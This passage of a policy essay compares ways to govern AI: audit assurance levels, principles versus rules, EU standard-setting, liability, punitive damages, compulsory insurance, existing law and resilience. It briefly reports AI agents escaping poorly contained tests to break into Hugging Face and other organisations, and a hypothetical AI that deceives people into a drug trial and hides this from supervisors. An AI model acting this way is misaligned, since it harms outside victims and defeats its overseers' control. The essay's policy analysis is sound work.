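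One conflict is that ordinary risk management starts with an organisation describing what its product is for and who will use it, while the most serious harm from a frontier model may come from a use the developer never intended. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A standard could require such a list today, although nobody could guarantee that it was complete.

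### Levels of assurance

The independent audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would have four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
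| AAL-2 | See more private information and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels prevent a company from presenting a brief outside test as proof that it is safe. An AAL-1 audit of a public model might not have examined the test environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. An AAL-2 audit would have been more likely to examine it, because it covers the company's wider practices. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid, because a change to a model can make the findings misleading within days or weeks.

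Even an auditor with complete access to an open-ended model could not test every use or every attack. But the auditor could check that the company ran the tests it described, that it didn't hide bad results, and that its security team can detect a theft. These questions about conduct have definite answers, so they suit a standard better than the question of whether the model is safe.

Auditors also need standards. Companies usually pay for their own audits, so Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw AI auditors' accreditation. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and might gain business from compulsory audits, which is a reason to look closely at the cost. But the co-authors also openly acknowledge that current methods are far from the two highest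 levels.

### Detailed rules or broad principles?

Regulators could write a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities with a particular procedure. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *From Principles to Rules*. Rules are easier to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty about what is expected, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new technology and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour it wants.

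Precise rules can leave loopholes. Under New York's hiring law, an employer can avoid an audit by giving the AI tool slightly less weight than the interview. California's frontier law is less precise, so a developer can dispute what its own framework requires, as OpenAI did.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for frontier AI, together with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Some requirements could be rules from the start. They list seven assumptions behind this advice:

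- frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

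The first two still look right in late 2026. The fourth and fifth make the recommendation risky, because a company with the wrong incentives would be interpreting a vague duty while supervised by a regulator that knows less than it does. The paper therefore treats building up the regulator's expertise as urgent, since without it principles would amount to self-regulation. AISI's work suggests that a government can acquire such expertise within a few years, but AISI is a research institute and cannot punish anyone.

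The last assumption is reasonable for OpenAI or Google but not for a ten-person company that sells a hiring tool. Such a company needs to know which results to calculate and how many applicants to include, which a detailed standard can specify. The case for principles is strongest for frontier safeguards, where a fixed procedure could be obsolete before a committee finished writing it. Even there, precise rules make sense for duties that don't depend on unsettled science, such as reporting incidents by a deadline.

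### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. On opening an inquiry, the Ombudsman also noted the group's objection that the public can't see who sits on JTC 21, whose interests the members represent, or the minutes of their meetings. The group wants experts to declare their employers and consultants to name their clients. It argues that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers.

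In February 2026 the Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that it has no power to interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. The Commission can refuse to cite an unsatisfactory standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on whether smaller companies and groups representing society can take part effectively.

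The complaint about dominance is hard to verify, partly because the Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing who the experts work for. The lack of such documents also weakens the Commission's assurance that the process is balanced. Trade unions and consumer groups do take part, and the consumer organisation ANEC has written a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. But a large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, and few charities can afford that. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

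Industry engineers are still the right people to answer many of the questions. They know how to record a system's decisions or protect it from tampering, and a committee without them would write unusable standards. But they have no special authority to decide how much worse a hiring tool may treat one group than another. Gipiškis and colleagues argue similarly that, for general-purpose models, the moral part of judging a risk should reflect what society finds acceptable. Lawmakers could set such limits themselves and ask the committee only how to measure them, much as Levy and Perl suggest for failure rates. The AI Act mostly doesn't set numerical limits, so the committee or the provider has to choose them.

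People affected by that choice may not be able to read the standard, because standards organisations generally sell their documents. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would make some standards mentioned in EU law free to read, if the Parliament and the Council agree. A rejected applicant could then find out what test the tool had to pass, but she would still need the test results to know whether it passed.

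## Would liability, existing law or stronger defences do the job instead?

Good standards take years to write, and for frontier models some of the necessary science doesn't exist yet. Critics of dedicated rules think governments should rely on other tools. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for good precautions before standards are written. Laws on discrimination, medical devices and computer crime already apply to much of what can go wrong with AI. And if networks and laboratories were better protected, a dangerous model would do less harm.

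### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published the following year. He identified four factors that should decide between them:

- **Knowledge.** Companies usually know more about their own risks than a government does. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to them. Where the government knows more, regulation is better.
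- **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which favours regulation.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** The same is true if victims don't know who harmed them, or can't afford to sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts cost money only after somebody has been harmed, whereas a regulator also has to inspect careful companies. This usually favours liability.

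Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation.

### Why a company might skip a worthwhile precaution

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society gains if the developer spends $50 million on a precaution that removes the risk. But a developer worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it does better by skipping the precaution.

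In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that a company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *x* is the developer's spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the developer's assets. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The developer will choose that level if victims are certain to sue and it can pay in full. If there were only a 50% chance that victims would sue, the developer's expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million.

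The example fits a start-up better than the richest developers. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. He finds little sign that major developers couldn't pay damages of $20 billion. But even these companies could not pay for a disaster that cost several trillion dollars.

Trout thinks other problems are more important for large developers. These developers are racing for market share, some of the benefits of their safety research go to competitors, and their founders tend to be overconfident. A company that underestimates a risk will take too little care even if it could pay for all the damage.

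### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main tool for governing frontier AI. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so courts don't have to decide how much care was reasonable. He accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company, and proposes making the company pay for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it.

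In Weil's example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the victims as punitive damages, giving each another $20 million.

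The calculation doesn't account for how rare near misses may be. If only one in ten such systems reveals its fault in a small accident, a developer can expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. Shavell's survey of the economics of liability, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), gives the standard correction, which is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them. The court would then have to award $20 billion, which many developers couldn't pay.

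Punitive damages also generally require malice or recklessness, and American courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change these doctrines.

He replies to doubts about the 0.2% figure that regulators have to estimate the same risk, earlier and with less information. This is true, but a regulator often doesn't need such a precise estimate. In the first example, the $50 million precaution is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,000. A jury needs a specific figure, and an estimate that is ten times too high makes the damages ten times too high.

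Weil acknowledges that his scheme fails if there are unlikely to be small warning incidents before a catastrophe, or if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that no court would hold a company liable for its rivals' accidents, even if its progress had pushed them to hurry.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants to require developers to buy liability insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. This is still part of his proposal, according to an announcement of a talk by him in February (Harvard College, 2026).

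If an insurer could cover the whole $100 billion in the first example, it would charge at least $100 million for the risk. The developer would save money by spending $50 million on the precaution, provided that the insurer could see the precaution and lower the price. But Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. That much insurance would cost about $20 million, and the developer would still bear $10 million of expected losses. The total of $30 million is less than the $50 million cost of the precaution, so the developer would skip it. The required cover would have to be at least $40 billion to change that decision.

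Compulsory insurance can make companies less careful. Shavell explains that this happens when insurers can't observe how careful a company is, because the insurer pays for accidents and the premium doesn't depend on the company's precautions. The same could happen with frontier AI, because insurers would find a developer's risk as hard to judge as the FRONTIER Act's assessors would.

Current insurance covers little of this risk. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. He recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages the largest developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to check the others' safety. Trout works for an AI insurer, although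 he says it didn't fund the research.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes an insurer owned by the developers. The insurer would raise more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. If the responsible company still couldn't pay, the rest of the industry would share the remaining bill. The paper acknowledges that outside investors know much less about the risk than the developers, so somebody would first have to assess it, which would be expensive.

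These insurance schemes would require much of what frontier laws require. A law would have to specify which models need insurance and how to measure their capabilities, and insurers would have to inspect the developers. Weil himself calls compulsory insurance a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. His version also begins only at deployment, which would be too late if someone stole the model during training.

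### Applying the factors to the three kinds of AI

| Factor | High-risk systems | General-purpose models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The vendor knows the tool but may not have tested it for bias | The provider knows the model, and its customers know the use | The developer knows most, but government testers know some dangers well |
| Ability to pay | Usually enough for individual cases | Usually enough, except for small downstream firms | Not enough for the worst disasters |
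| Chance of escaping suit | High, because victims rarely learn what happened | High, because several companies may have caused the fault | High if a criminal uses a stolen or open model, lower if a developer's own agent attacks |
| Administrative cost | Many small cases, each expensive to prove | Long disputes between technical experts | Few lawsuits, but regular testing and inspection |

The main weakness of liability for high-risk systems is that a company may cause harm and never be sued. Suppose a biased hiring tool costs each wrongly rejected applicant $20,000, but only one in a hundred discovers the bias and wins a case. Under Shavell's correction, the vendor would have to pay that applicant $2 million to bear the full cost of its mistakes. Testing the tool before anyone used it would probably be cheaper.

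Liability is more promising between a model provider and the companies that build on the model. These companies know when their products have failed, can hire lawyers and can negotiate contracts in advance. But the provider can use its market power to shift the cost onto them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms don't stop an injured stranger from suing the provider, but they can leave the final bill with a customer who can't inspect or retrain the model.

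For frontier models, liability works best in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim noticed the attack, the harm was limited and OpenAI identified its own agents. It works worst for catastrophes because, as Weil wrote in the magazine Noema, a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the point where damages would bankrupt it.

Governments can combine these tools. In Shavell's model, a regulator can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard based on the average. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the riskiest. If companies are also liable, many of the riskier ones will do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower it. But if companies can't pay damages or are rarely sued, liability adds nothing and the regulator should not lower the standard.

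The model therefore supports fairly light rules combined with liability for harm that companies can pay for, and stricter rules for the worst disasters. But it assumes companies obey the standard, and New York's hiring law shows they may not.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently doesn't see liability as a replacement for safety rules.

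### Does existing law already cover AI?

An American employer that rejects people because of their race breaks discrimination law whether it uses software or a recruiter. A lender has to tell a rejected borrower the main reasons, however it made the decision. Wang and colleagues note that regulators were applying such laws to AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. These laws don't need a definition of AI, and they cover ordinary software that an AI law would miss.

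Existing law can also adapt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. This should help a patient injured by faulty medical software but not a rejected job applicant, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination.

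The Dutch benefits scandal shows the main weakness of relying on existing law. The tax office was already breaking data protection law, but the regulator did not act until years later, and its fine was about one six-hundredth of what the government has since paid in compensation. A duty to document and test the model would have given officials a chance to notice the violation before families lost their homes, even though it would not have given the parents a new right.

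Protection also depends on whether the government wants to enforce the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning policies that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Biased software often causes this kind of harm. Applicants can still sue, but the employer or vendor holds the evidence they need.

Existing law fits general-purpose chat models less well. A patient who asks one about breathlessness, for example, gets little protection from the rules on medical devices. Lawmakers could fix this without a general AI law by amending medical law, for example to cover any product that gives individual diagnoses.

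Computer crime law has a different gap, because it mainly targets people who mean to break into a system, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to such cases. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, their bill would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they did not adopt reasonable safeguards.

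At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His bill would work better alongside frontier rules than instead of them. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, and an agreed standard would help them. Liability based on what a developer knew can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities. The words "had reason to know" reduce that problem, and a duty to test would reduce it further.

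### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of the model, and developed a broader view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. This would give people time to adapt, so they want policy to build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it.

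They prefer resilience to keeping powerful models in a few hands partly because they doubt that such control can last. Training methods spread and costs fall, so a country that relied on restriction would be badly prepared when those restrictions failed. Restriction can also create weaknesses. If everyone depends on two or three models, a single fault can affect everyone, and defenders may lose access to tools for finding flaws in their own systems.

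Some events in 2026 support this view. The agents that attacked outside organisations reached them through badly contained tests, and AISI responded with ordinary security measures. Open models also catch up with the best closed ones within months, so restricting a model can't protect anyone for long.

Attackers can adopt AI faster than businesses do. A hospital may need years to replace an old computer system, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it appears. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but someone then has to repair every affected machine without interrupting its work.

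Delaying a model's general release can give defenders time to repair vulnerable systems. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After four months a quarter would still be vulnerable, and after six months an eighth. A developer that gave defenders early access and kept the model from everyone else for six months would leave attackers far fewer targets. If nobody used the time to make repairs, the delay would achieve almost nothing. At least for cyberattacks, then, restricting access and strengthening defences depend on each other.

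Defenders also need to know which threats to prepare for. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that developers have become better at finding dangerous capabilities, but that there is much less in place to ensure anyone acts on the findings. He proposes a government clearinghouse that would send developers' reports to groups of specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, for example to cut off a compromised system.

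The clearinghouse could also identify weaknesses that affect several companies. A trick that gets around one developer's safeguards may work on other companies' similar models before those companies have finished their own reviews. Mehta's scheme is untested and would begin as a voluntary pilot. It would depend on reports about internal models. A duty to make such reports is itself a frontier rule, so better defences make some of these rules more useful.

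Resilience also means different things for different dangers. Well-organised companies can repair software within weeks, but better vaccines and laboratory controls can take years. A rejected job applicant can't defend herself against a biased score she doesn't know about. Resilience is therefore a serious alternative to restricting frontier models, but hardly an alternative to testing hiring tools.

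### Compliance costs

The cost figures in this debate are mostly forecasts. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission had a reason to present its proposal as affordable, and it made the estimate before lawmakers changed the text.

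The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated the total cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that most AI systems would not be high-risk and so would not bear these costs. Neither side could measure the actual costs in 2021, and the high-risk duties still haven't taken effect.

CCIA's $600 billion estimate for overriding state AI laws has the same weakness, and most of it is expected tax revenue rather than money companies have spent on compliance.

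AISI's tests provide real figures for only a small part of the cost. A typical successful attack on the Zero Energy network cost less than $500 to run, but AISI needed months to build the network. Expert labour is therefore likely to be the main expense of testing, and developers could share that expense if several of them used the same tests. A delayed release may cost much more, but only the developer knows how much, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

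### Do the rules protect large companies?

Compliance often has a fixed cost. A $500,000 audit would take 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.0025% for one that earns $20 billion. The large company may welcome a rule that hurts it less than its competitors. Frontier laws mostly avoid this burden on smaller developers by exempting them, but the AI Act's high-risk duties also apply to small vendors of hiring or medical tools.

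Large companies can also influence the rules. MeriTalk reports that Hawley accuses AI companies of supporting measures that would exempt them from competition law and let them help write the regulations. His concern is reasonable, given how many industry engineers already work on European standards. The same concern applies to the insurance proposals, since an insurer owned by the largest developers could set terms that newcomers can't meet. Shavell warns that requiring companies to have a minimum amount of money can exclude some whose work would do more good than harm.

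### Open-source developers

A developer that gives away its model may have no revenue to pay for audits, and can't withdraw the model or monitor its users. Rules that assume developers control their models can therefore amount to a ban on open release. The EU's lighter duties for ordinary open models and the size thresholds in California and New York reduce this danger. Mehta wants to exempt small and open-source projects from heavy requirements.

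Strict liability might be harder on open-source developers than dedicated AI rules. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists modified one of its open models to make a biological weapon. A small developer could face the same claim without Meta's money, and would have to decide whether to publish a useful model that strangers might later misuse. The claim that dedicated rules will damage open-source AI is still a prediction, and any such damage should be compared with what liability would do.

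### Overlapping rules

One objection to separate AI rules is that a company can face several sets of rules for one product. The hospital's triage assistant, for example, has to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law. The EU accepted part of this objection in 2026 when it moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime.

In the United States, the overlap is mainly between states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. No company is likely to be subject to all 131 laws, so the count doesn't measure how much any company has to do. Measuring that burden would require listing the duties that apply to a particular product and working out which conflict or require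 the same work twice.
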